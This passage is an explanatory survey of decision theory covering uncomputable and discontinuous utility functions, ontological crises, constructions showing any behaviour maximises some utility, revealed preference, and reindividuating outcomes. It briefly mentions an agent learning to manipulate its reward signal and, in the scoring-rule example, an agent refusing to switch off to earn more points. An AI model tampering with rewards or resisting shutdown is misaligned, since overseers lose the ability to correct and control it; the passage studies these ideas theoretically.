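The problem in the button example also arises with a common wish. Many people want a species never to die out, and no finite number of years of survival can confirm that it never will. If they instead valued each year of survival, with later years counting for less and less so that the total stayed finite, their utility function would be continuous.

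If a utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and nothing if it never acts. Acting one step later always earns more, so no policy is optimal. With finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. For instance, if the reward also shrank by 10% with every step, the utility function would be continuous and the agent would do best to act at step 4.

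This is not a reason to reject the button example. Its utility function is discontinuous, but pressing the button on any day is an optimal policy. The function is also lower semicomputable, a weaker standard that Wyeth and Hutter use, which requires only that a program can approach the true value from below. The program can output −10 until the button is pressed and 10 afterwards. Its output is eventually correct in every history, but until the button is pressed, nobody can tell whether the output is final.

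### Giving values to propositions

Demski's alternative uses a version of expected-utility theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent assigns both probabilities and *desirabilities* to propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will press the button today". If we split a proposition p into cases p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, exactly one of which must hold if p is true, then

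Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂)P(p₂ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p),

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. The desirability of a proposition is thus the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is.

The formula resembles the one for expected utility, but its cases need not be final outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each case is itself an uncertain prospect that the agent could split further, so the theory does not distinguish between desirability and expected desirability. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be split, for example by adding the result of a coin toss. Under this assumption, no proposition is maximally specific, so none can serve as a world and the agent never has to evaluate one.

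The theorem still assumes completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, so it does not apply to agents with preferential gaps. It replaces independence with an axiom called Averaging, which requires the agent to rank "p or q" between p and q when the two cannot both be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of the framework, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. This person must rank visiting one or the other below certainly visiting the first and above certainly visiting the second.

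Another axiom, Impartiality, is less intuitive. Suppose that p and q are equally desirable, that r is better, and that no two of them can be true together. If the agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r", it must consider p and q equally probable, since r would have more weight when paired with the less probable of the two. Impartiality requires the agent to remain indifferent when we replace r with any other proposition that is incompatible with p and q and differs from them in desirability. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

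A drawback of giving up worlds is that an agent's preferences may no longer determine a single probability function, as they do in Savage's theorem. In Jeffrey's theory, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from preferences, though it should not worry anyone who thinks beliefs are more than patterns of preference.

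Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it considers possible, which can include propositions about its own choices.

### Updating without a computable function

Suppose the agent in the button example initially gives a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button. It spreads the other half over the days, giving a probability of 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ to first pressing on day n, which is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. Each day without a press makes "never" more likely.

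| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

After three days, for instance, "never" still has its original probability of 1/2, and all the later days together have 1/16. The probability of ever pressing is then 1/16 divided by 9/16, or 1/9, and the desirability is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8.

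These values satisfy Jeffrey's formula. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that the agent presses the button on day 1, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance that it doesn't press it that day, worth −10/3. The average is 0, as in the first row. The agent can calculate every row without finding out whether it will ever press the button, even though no program can compute the underlying utility function. Since "I press the button today" is worth 10, the agent presses it immediately.

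The calculation is easy because the agent starts with a definite probability of never pressing. In a review printed below the essay, Vanessa Kosoy describes a case where the agent isn't given this probability and cannot compute it. Suppose coin flips select a random computer program, and something presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the probability that anything ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which is uncomputable. The desirability of the arrangement is 20Ω − 10, so no program could determine, for every sure payoff we might offer instead, whether the agent should accept it.

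Jeffrey's theory therefore lets an agent act on some uncomputable utility functions, but only when it has suitable beliefs. Kosoy doubts that this is often the case. She also questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and would rather understand the computable ones properly before generalising. The wish that a species never die out is some evidence that people have such preferences, though a continuous substitute might satisfy them equally well.

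Demski prefers a less demanding standard than Jeffrey's axioms, based on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. But he concedes that if waiting brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever, because it always expects to press it later. It would then end up with −10 even though its beliefs were coherent by this standard. Kosoy is not convinced that logical induction solves the problem of uncomputable utility functions.

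### When the theory of the world changes

Even a computable utility function can become unusable if the agent changes its mind about what the world contains. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its new description of the world may not include them. The old function assigns no value to the states the new theory describes.

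One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's observations, which it will have whatever theory it adopts. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, takes this approach by trying to maximise the rewards it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. In his earlier paper, de Blanc compares such a utility function to caring about your perceptions of your family rather than about your family.

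That paper also proves that such a function can be computable and still unusable. Suppose the agent gives every computable environment some probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit on each probability. If the agent's utility function over observations is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, much as in the St Petersburg game. However quickly the probabilities shrink, the utilities in some environments grow faster. A bounded function avoids this, and so do some unbounded functions that are uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of observations is the length of the shortest program that produces it, every policy has a finite expected utility.

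De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the new theory. He considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. To evaluate each of the five positions, the agent works out the probability that the position corresponds to each of the original four, then averages the utilities of those four, weighted by those probabilities.

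A search program looked for the correspondence between the two models that let each best predict the other's results, both what happens when the agent moves and what it sees. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had 0, as one would hope.

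The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same correspondence would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. The value for the middle position comes from the translation method. Nothing in the old function implied it, and a different method could have produced a different value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

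Demski's approach could make these crises less severe, because an agent that values the proposition "this room is warm" can keep valuing it when its theory of atoms changes. Kosoy agrees that the problem is real, but considers this only a hint of a solution. Jeffrey's theory does not specify what language the agent's propositions are in, or how observations should change their desirabilities. Without these details, we cannot tell whether "this room is warm" means the same thing before and after the change.

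Kosoy also argues that the agent can keep its utility function. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that retains a utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with a kind that allows for sets of probability distributions. It offers a solution to the change-of-theory problem, although she acknowledges drawbacks, chiefly the monotonicity principle, which restricts the preferences an agent can have.

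## Why any behaviour can be represented as maximising something

Even when a utility function exists and an agent can compute it, expected-utility theory faces the objection that such functions are too easy to find. Two constructions produce a utility function for any behaviour.

### Rewarding whatever the agent does

A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. The situation may include the agent's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes an arbitrary policy and scores each step by

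U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility U of a complete course of action is the sum of its scores. If the steps go on forever, later ones must count for less so that the total stays finite. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so following the policy maximises U. This remains true if chance affects what the agent observes, because the agent scores 1 whatever happens. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy is, so it applies to aimless twitching as well as to expert chess play.

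The proof assumes that the agent cannot change the number of steps. Suppose the policy is to wait for two steps and switch off at the third. An agent that refuses to switch off loses a point at that step, but it can earn more points afterwards by doing whatever the policy prescribes in its new position.

Two other versions of the construction avoid this problem. The proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action, so the agent can never make up for departing from the policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reward the agent only while its history belongs to a chosen set. If the set contains only histories that follow the policy, a single departure ends the rewards permanently.

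| Scoring rule | Total for switching off at step 3 | Total for refusing, then complying for two more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a prescribed action, otherwise 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 for a prescribed action, otherwise −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 for each step while the whole history complies | 3 | 2 |

Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward function from users' feedback and training AI systems on it. They use the construction to show that a reward function for the desired behaviour exists. They call this example trivial and add that a learning system might be unable to represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

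Policies that involve randomness are a partial exception. If an agent tosses a coin each morning to choose between tea and coffee, the second scoring rule gives 0 to both drinks, so tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always drinking tea. No utility function over drinks could make the coin toss strictly better than both, because its expected utility is the average of the two drinks' utilities. A deterministic policy is the only optimal one under this rule, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

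All of these constructions need a utility function that can depend on the agent's actions and, if the policy responds to earlier events, on those events too. An observer who has seen the agent act only once can find a utility function that fits what it did without knowing its full policy. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, the agent could have a utility function that rates the observed history above every other.

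### Valuing everything equally

A second construction gives every outcome the same utility, c. The probabilities in any prospect add up to 1, so every prospect has an expected utility of c. Any choice the agent makes therefore maximises expected utility.

Outcomes in this construction can be anything, including sums of money, final states or whole histories. The construction requires us to count an agent as maximising even when its choice only ties for best, and it cannot represent an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another.

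The constant function causes a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and these always include the constant ones. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that requiring a method to always recognise an agent with a reward of zero does not solve the problem. Such an agent could behave in any way, so the method would have to infer a reward of zero from every behaviour, and it would be wrong about every agent that does want something.

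Neither construction helps to predict behaviour. The constant function permits any behaviour, and although Shah's function permits only what the agent actually does, we need to know what that is before we can write the function.

### What the theorem constrains

People can have cyclic preferences, which violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem therefore does not imply that everyone satisfies the axioms, even if everyone maximises some utility function.

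A policy reveals only some of an agent's preferences, so treating it as the full set is a mistake. Suppose an agent could bring about any of three histories and picks the first. We learn that the first has at least as high a utility as the other two, but not how the agent ranks the second against the third, or whether it would swap the second for an even chance of the first or the third. The theorem is about rankings like these for every pair of prospects. Shah's function supplies the missing rankings, and they satisfy the axioms because they come from expected utilities. But this shows only that an agent with well-behaved preferences could have acted the same way.

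Shah notes that if the world is deterministic, the axioms about probabilities have nothing to apply to. Only transitivity is left, and we can satisfy it by putting the chosen history at the top of a ranking. Adding chance changes little if we know only the agent's policy, because the policy leads to one prospect out of all those the agent could have brought about, and we still observe a single choice. The agent may make thousands of decisions, but each follows a different history. If the history is part of the outcome, the agent never faces the same two outcomes twice and has no opportunity to contradict itself.

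We can write a utility function for the academic who paid the dean $60 to end up with the original contract by giving the highest utility to making exactly those three trades. But the academic's preferences among the contracts still form a cycle. AI Impacts replies to Shah this way, arguing that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. If they conflict, the agent has a reason to revise them even if an observer could make sense of its behaviour. A behaviourist cannot reply in quite the same way, but can ask how the academic would choose between each pair of contracts when offered nothing else.

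With a richer set of preferences, there may be no function that fits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov reward functions, which depend on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. They considered tasks that specify which behaviours are acceptable or how to rank behaviours, and proved that some of these tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function.

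*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an example in which an agent starts in one of two rooms at random and chooses at each step which room to be in next. The reward at each step counts half as much as the reward at the step before. The agent has four deterministic policies: always go to the left room, always go to the right room, always stay and always switch. A reward function that depends on the current room and the next one can make any of these policies optimal, but it can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. For instance, it cannot rank both "always left" and "always right" above both "stay" and "switch", because the values of "always left" and "always right" add up to 1.5 times the value of staying plus 0.5 times the value of switching. Their average must therefore lie between the values of staying and switching.

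### When only the final state counts

The essay *a simple toy coherence theorem* examines what happens if utility depends only on where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent can walk between any two of three rooms, A, B and C, at each step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B and C, because an agent starting in A could have ended up in either. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must have the same utility.

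The essay proves a general version for deterministic worlds. A policy reveals an inconsistent preference between two final states if both are reachable on more than one occasion and the policy sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other. The policy can then be optimal only if the two states have equal utility. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility function. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some utility function that isn't constant.

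This result depends on both the restriction to final states and our knowledge of the whole policy. If we could also reward individual steps, we could reward the agent for staying put, and the policy would be optimal. If we had only seen the agent start in A and stay there, we could explain its behaviour by assigning 1 to A and 0 to the other rooms.

The result also does not show that staying put is irrational, since an agent with preferential gaps between the rooms may have no reason to move. The constant function would wrongly describe such an agent as indifferent.

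### Allais's two choices

When prospects involve chance, two choices are enough to rule out every utility function over the outcomes. In Allais's example, preferring the sure $2400 to the three-prize lottery requires

u($2400) > 0.33u($2500) + 0.66u($2400) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring a 33% chance of $2500 to a 34% chance of $2400 requires

0.33u($2500) + 0.67u($0) > 0.34u($2400) + 0.66u($0).

Subtracting 0.66u($2400) from both sides of the first inequality, and 0.66u($0) from both sides of the second, leaves

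0.34u($2400) > 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0)

0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0) > 0.34u($2400).

These inequalities contradict each other whatever utilities we assign to the three sums, so the proof doesn't assume that people want more money. Both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of $2400. Replacing this with a 66% chance of nothing in both options produces the second pair. By the independence axiom, the replacement should not affect which option is better.

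But the contradiction requires strict preferences, and a choice alone does not show that a preference is strict. If the utilities of $0, $2400 and $2500 are 0, 33 and 34, the two options in each pair have the same expected utility. Someone with this utility function could make Allais's choices by picking arbitrarily between them.

We can rule out this explanation by making the sure payment slightly worse. Suppose a person would take even $2399 for sure over the first lottery, and still takes the 33% chance of $2500 in the second case. The second choice implies that the first lottery is worth at least u($2400), so u($2399) must be at least u($2400). This is impossible if more money always has higher utility. Anyone who defends these choices must then distinguish between outcomes that pay the same amount.

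### Two shopping trips

Choices can rule out utility functions even when no probabilities are involved. Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans on two trips. On the first, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans $2, and the shopper buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans. On the second, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans.

| | Prices (rice, beans) | Cost of 1 kg rice, 2 kg beans | Cost of 2 kg rice, 1 kg beans | Bought |
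|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1, $2 | $5 | $4 | 1 kg rice, 2 kg beans |
| Second trip | $2, $1 | $4 | $5 | 2 kg rice, 1 kg beans |

On each trip, the shopper could have bought the other trip's bundle and had a dollar left over, enough for another third of a kilo of each food. So if more food is always better, the first trip's bundle must have a higher utility than the second's. The same reasoning about the second trip shows that it must also have a lower one. No utility function on which more is better can fit both purchases, but a constant function does, because it makes all bundles equally good.

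In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that purchases have this problem exactly when they violate a condition now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. GARP forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. The two shopping trips form the shortest possible cycle.

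*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) states the result for any finite list of prices and purchases. The list satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise a *locally non-satiated* utility function, meaning one where every bundle has a better one nearby, which excludes constant functions. If any locally non-satiated function fits, so does a continuous one for which more is always better.

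The theorem also provides a recipe for the function. For each purchase t, at prices pₜ and with bundle xₜ, we look for a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that every pair of purchases satisfies

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

On both shopping trips, the unchosen bundle is $1 cheaper, so we need u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

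Now suppose the shopper had bought the $4 bundle each time. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, and we can satisfy them by setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1. The recipe then gives a bundle with r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans a utility of r + 2b − 4 or 2r + b − 4, whichever is smaller. But we could also have set either u₁ or u₂ to 0.5 and left the other at 0, so the purchases don't reveal which bundle the shopper likes more. For this reason, Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the function.

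A single purchase cannot violate GARP. If the shopper had made only the first trip, a function equal to the cost of each bundle at that day's prices would fit the purchase, since the shopper spent the whole $5. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) observe in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, utility maximisation has no testable implications unless we restrict the function. The restriction that more is better is easy to defend for rice and beans, though it would be a poor assumption about medicine or luggage. We must also assume that the shopper's tastes stayed the same between the two trips, because if utility can depend on the date, the purchases are again consistent with utility maximisation.

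### Sylvester the dentist

Adrian Piper, in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, argues that defenders of utility maximisation can make it an empty requirement without noticing. Piper imagines Sylvester, who wants to be a dentist, to be a poet and to make lots of money. Sylvester concludes that being a rich dentist would make him happier overall than being a poet. But he finds himself writing poetry, going to readings and publishing a little magazine while he neglects his practice. This deeply troubles him, and he regrets the income he is giving up.

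A defender could answer that poetry must have become more important to Sylvester than his other ends, so he is maximising after all. Piper objects that any action could then satisfy the requirement, because we would always rearrange the agent's priorities afterwards to fit the action. The defender could instead deny that Sylvester's pursuit of poetry is a genuine action, but publishing a magazine is plainly something he does. The denial would also make the requirement impossible to break, because anything that broke it would not count as an action.

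Piper's charge succeeds against anyone who infers Sylvester's ends solely from what he does. It is weaker against a mentalist, who can treat his earlier judgement and continuing regret as evidence of what he values. On that view, Sylvester has a utility function and fails to maximise it. His priorities might really have changed, but we could ask for evidence of that, such as whether he has stopped regretting the lost income.

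A behaviourist can also avoid the charge by fixing in advance what utility may depend on and then observing enough choices. Any behaviour maximises something if utility may depend on the agent's own actions and everything that preceded them, or if the function may be constant. But if utility may depend only on an amount of money or a basket of food, and more is better, two choices can be enough to show that the agent isn't maximising any such function.

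## How finely outcomes may be described

Two purchases can prove a shopper inconsistent if only amounts of food matter. But people also care whether a choice is polite, brave or fair, which can depend on the other options. Amartya Sen described a guest whose host offers two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. If outcomes are described only by which fruit the guest gets, these choices form a cycle that no utility function fits.

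Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, notes that theorists often defend such choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host with the small one, but not if it leaves the host with an orange. If we count these as two outcomes, the polite one goes to the top of the guest's ranking and the rude one to the bottom, and the cycle disappears. Decision theorists call this move *reindividuation*, and it also removes the contradiction from Allais's choices. It is hard to say when the move is legitimate.

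### Maurice's holidays

John Broome turned this difficulty into an argument against a popular view of rationality. Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who stop there, from moderate Humeans, who add that some sets of preferences are irrational to hold together. One of the moderates' constraints concerns means and ends. If you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and don't care about the actions themselves, you should not prefer B to A. They also require preferences to be consistent, usually as defined by the axioms of decision theory.

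Broome's example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks that turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. (Turning them down for Rome seems to him cultured.) His preferences form a cycle, although each of them makes sense. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes:

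home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

Broome's argument, which Mamou reconstructs in much the same way, has seven steps.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, yet they form a cycle.
3. We can reconcile these claims by splitting "home" into two outcomes.
4. But if we may split outcomes whenever we like, we can remove any cycle, so transitivity forbids nothing.
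5. To prevent this, a principle of rationality must either restrict the splitting or require indifference between some of the resulting outcomes.
6. A moderate Humean cannot accept either kind of principle, because both imply that some preferences are irrational by themselves.
7. The moderate Humean view therefore collapses into the extreme one.

The fourth step works for any cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into A₁, "A when the alternative is B", and A₂, "A when the alternative is C". The preferences then become A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂, which has no cycle. We could also label every outcome with its alternative. Maurice's three holidays would then become six outcomes, each appearing in only one of his choices. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so it would never apply to his choices.

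Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a case in which splitting outcomes looks like cheating. Herb is an investor whose only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Renault, but hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, or Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen. His preferences seem cyclic, but they too become transitive if we split "Fiat" according to what else he could buy, just as we split "home".

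### Broome's two remedies

Broome suggests two ways to treat Maurice and Herb differently. Under the *principle of individuation*, outcomes count as distinct if and only if some difference between them could justify a preference. Under the *requirement of indifference*, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between any two outcomes whose differences could not justify a preference.

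Suppose the availability of Volkswagen shares is no reason to like Fiat shares less. Under the principle of individuation, Herb's two Fiat outcomes are the same outcome, so his preferences still form a cycle. Under the requirement of indifference, they are different outcomes that he must rank equally, which he cannot do while ranking one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen. Herb is therefore irrational under either principle, but Maurice is not irrational if cowardice is a reason to like staying at home less.

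A moderate Humean cannot adopt either remedy. Both make it irrational for Herb to like Fiat shares less when Volkswagen shares are available, even though this preference is consistent with all his others. Broome welcomes the result. His theory is about how good outcomes are, and he holds that a difference between two outcomes justifies a preference between them if it makes one better than the other.

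Filipović doubts that Broome's test can sort the cases, and changes Maurice's story to show why. Maurice now expects that if he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down the real thing. To decide whether this makes staying at home worse, we seem to need to know whether he is reasonable to mind, which the test was supposed to settle. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. Otherwise, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. So the test is hard to apply to feelings, though it may still work for clearer cases such as cowardice.

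In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts a principle of this kind but amends it. If rationality required a preferential gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, no preference between them would be rational, so Broome's principle would count them as the same outcome. Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Gustafsson defends the amended principle against an apparent contradiction. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, yet one and three are different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each cup with a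 three-lump cup, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from it.

### Choices nobody could face

In 1996 James Dreier tried to save the moderate Humean view without limiting what people may care about. He applied transitivity to imaginary choices as well as real ones. Maurice prefers home to Rome when those are his options, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because mountaineering would then be the alternative to staying at home. But he can imagine how he would rank the two if cowardice didn't come into it. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all. Dreier would also call Maurice irrational if he had never noticed the cycle, or did not care which alternative he was turning down.

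Mamou objects that people whose preferences make sense can fail this test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome when those are the options, because being in Italy makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she prefers "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, since she would rather ski than stay at home.

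We have split the wrong outcome. If we split "Rome" instead, Mauricette can rank Rome without homesickness first, then mountaineering, then home, then Rome with homesickness. Mamou accepts that Dreier could avoid the problem by testing every imaginary comparison, but thinks this is too much to ask of people before they may describe their own options.

Mamou's other counterexample is Alanis, who is just like Mauricette except that she prefers "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. She loves skiing, but not as much as the relief of having avoided homesickness in Rome. Alanis passes Dreier's test, but Mamou thinks this does not justify her choices, because her cycle comes from how she feels about Rome. A Humean can accept Alanis's preferences because they form a consistent ranking, which is all the moderate Humean view requires.

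Herb is a harder case because he can also pass the test. Filipović points out that he could naturally prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, since he hates Fiat only when Volkswagen is available. Anyone else with cyclic preferences could have suitable imaginary preferences too. Dreier has shown that transitivity forbids some combinations of real and imaginary preferences but permits every pattern of preferences between options that people can actually choose between. Broome accepts that moderate Humeans can say this much, and thinks their position is untenable if they can say no more.

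Gustafsson tries to replace the imaginary choices with real ones. In his view, Maurice may care about being a coward but not about which alternative he turned down. Maurice must therefore be indifferent between "home when the alternative is Rome" and "home without cowardice", and the amended principle counts them as one outcome. He could face a real choice between staying at home without cowardice and mountaineering, for instance if he had just returned from a dangerous climb. If he would choose mountaineering even then, his preferences form an ordinary cycle that a trader could exploit. But a moderate Humean cannot use this solution, because it depends on a claim about what Maurice may care about.

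### Describing everything that matters

Decision theory assigns attitudes to outcomes, but Philip Pettit (1991) thinks that people want outcomes because of their properties. Going to the cinema, for example, may be fun but disappoint one's mother. To know whether two outcomes are the same, we need to know which properties matter to the agent, and Pettit uses everyday psychology to identify them. He concludes that decision theory depends on everyday psychology. Mamou finds the appeal to everyday psychology unsupported, and Filipović notes that Pettit himself did not regard the resulting theory as practical, which makes it a poor guide to how people should choose.

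It is also unclear whether everyday psychology could supply detailed enough descriptions. Thoma observes that everyday explanations appeal to simple desires, such as the desire to drink coffee. Decision theory needs preferences about more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. We might learn from everyday psychology that Maurice dislikes cowardice, but not how many versions of "staying at home" he distinguishes.

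Mamou argues that Broome asks decision theory to do something outside its scope. The theory applies only to a problem that has already been described, and it assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. For example, a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball lists only the payoffs as outcomes. If the agent also enjoyed looking at certain colours, the problem would need different outcomes. Maurice may describe his options as three holidays or as four outcomes, but he cannot claim that both descriptions include exactly what matters to him. He is irrational if the three-way description does, but not if the four-way one does.

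An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why the assumption matters. Told that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, most subjects preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the same options were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 people would. Theorists usually call these preferences inconsistent. Mamou points out that they are inconsistent only if the subjects care about nothing except how many people live and die, so that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome.

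Mamou also considers whether Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem, since the desirability of a proposition does not depend on how we divide it into cases. Suppose home has a desirability of 10 without cowardice and 0 with it, while Rome has 6 and mountaineering 4. If Maurice doesn't yet know the alternative and thinks cowardice is as likely as not, staying at home has a desirability of 5, between Rome and mountaineering. It rises to 10 if he learns that the alternative is Rome, and falls to 0 if he learns that it is mountaineering. These numbers are consistent, but they depend on Maurice valuing the two versions of home differently. Herb could assign numbers to Fiat in the same way, so we still need to know which distinctions are legitimate.

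Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to answer this question, but philosophers have not developed one very far. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that they usually start from a well-defined set of options and seldom ask what makes something an option. Mamou also concedes that an argument against Humeans might succeed within the new theory. Filipović thinks it would, because a theory that lets agents decide what matters will permit Herb's description, and one that overrules them will contain claims about what they may care about. Fumagalli answered the charge of triviality in 2020, but Filipović sees little difference between those answers and Broome's or Mamou's when it comes to advice about how to choose.

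Filipović gives a general reason to think that agents' preferences will never be cyclic when outcomes are described as the agents themselves would describe them. An agent whose preferences seem cyclic must value some outcome differently in different comparisons, and will usually have a reason. If that reason matters to the agent, it belongs in the description of the outcome, and the cycle disappears. The same interests determine how the agent distinguishes outcomes and how it ranks them, so the two are unlikely to conflict.

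Gustafsson's coffee drinker wants to eat less sugar and so prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because the cups in each pair taste the same. The drinker also has a sweet tooth and prefers three lumps to one. These preferences form a cycle, even if the drinker cares only about the taste of the coffee and the amount of sugar in it. A finer description of each outcome, which included the other cups available, could remove the cycle if the drinker started to care about those cups. But the drinker may sincerely deny caring about them, and then no finer description is true to what the drinker values.

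Herb's story obscures this possibility because it leaves unclear whether a higher return is his only objective. If it is, what else he could have bought makes no difference to him, and a full description of the outcomes will not mention it. His preferences are then cyclic and violate the moderate Humean's constraint on means and ends. If he instead hates owning Fiat shares when he could have had Volkswagen, a higher return is not his only objective. That taste is peculiar, but moderate Humeans don't claim to rule out peculiar tastes.

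Filipović also describes a version of Herb who expects Italian car companies to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That expectation is a belief about returns, and Hume allowed us to criticise preferences that rest on false beliefs. If all of Herb's preferences followed the returns he expected, he would have to expect Fiat to beat Renault, Renault to beat Volkswagen and Volkswagen to beat Fiat.

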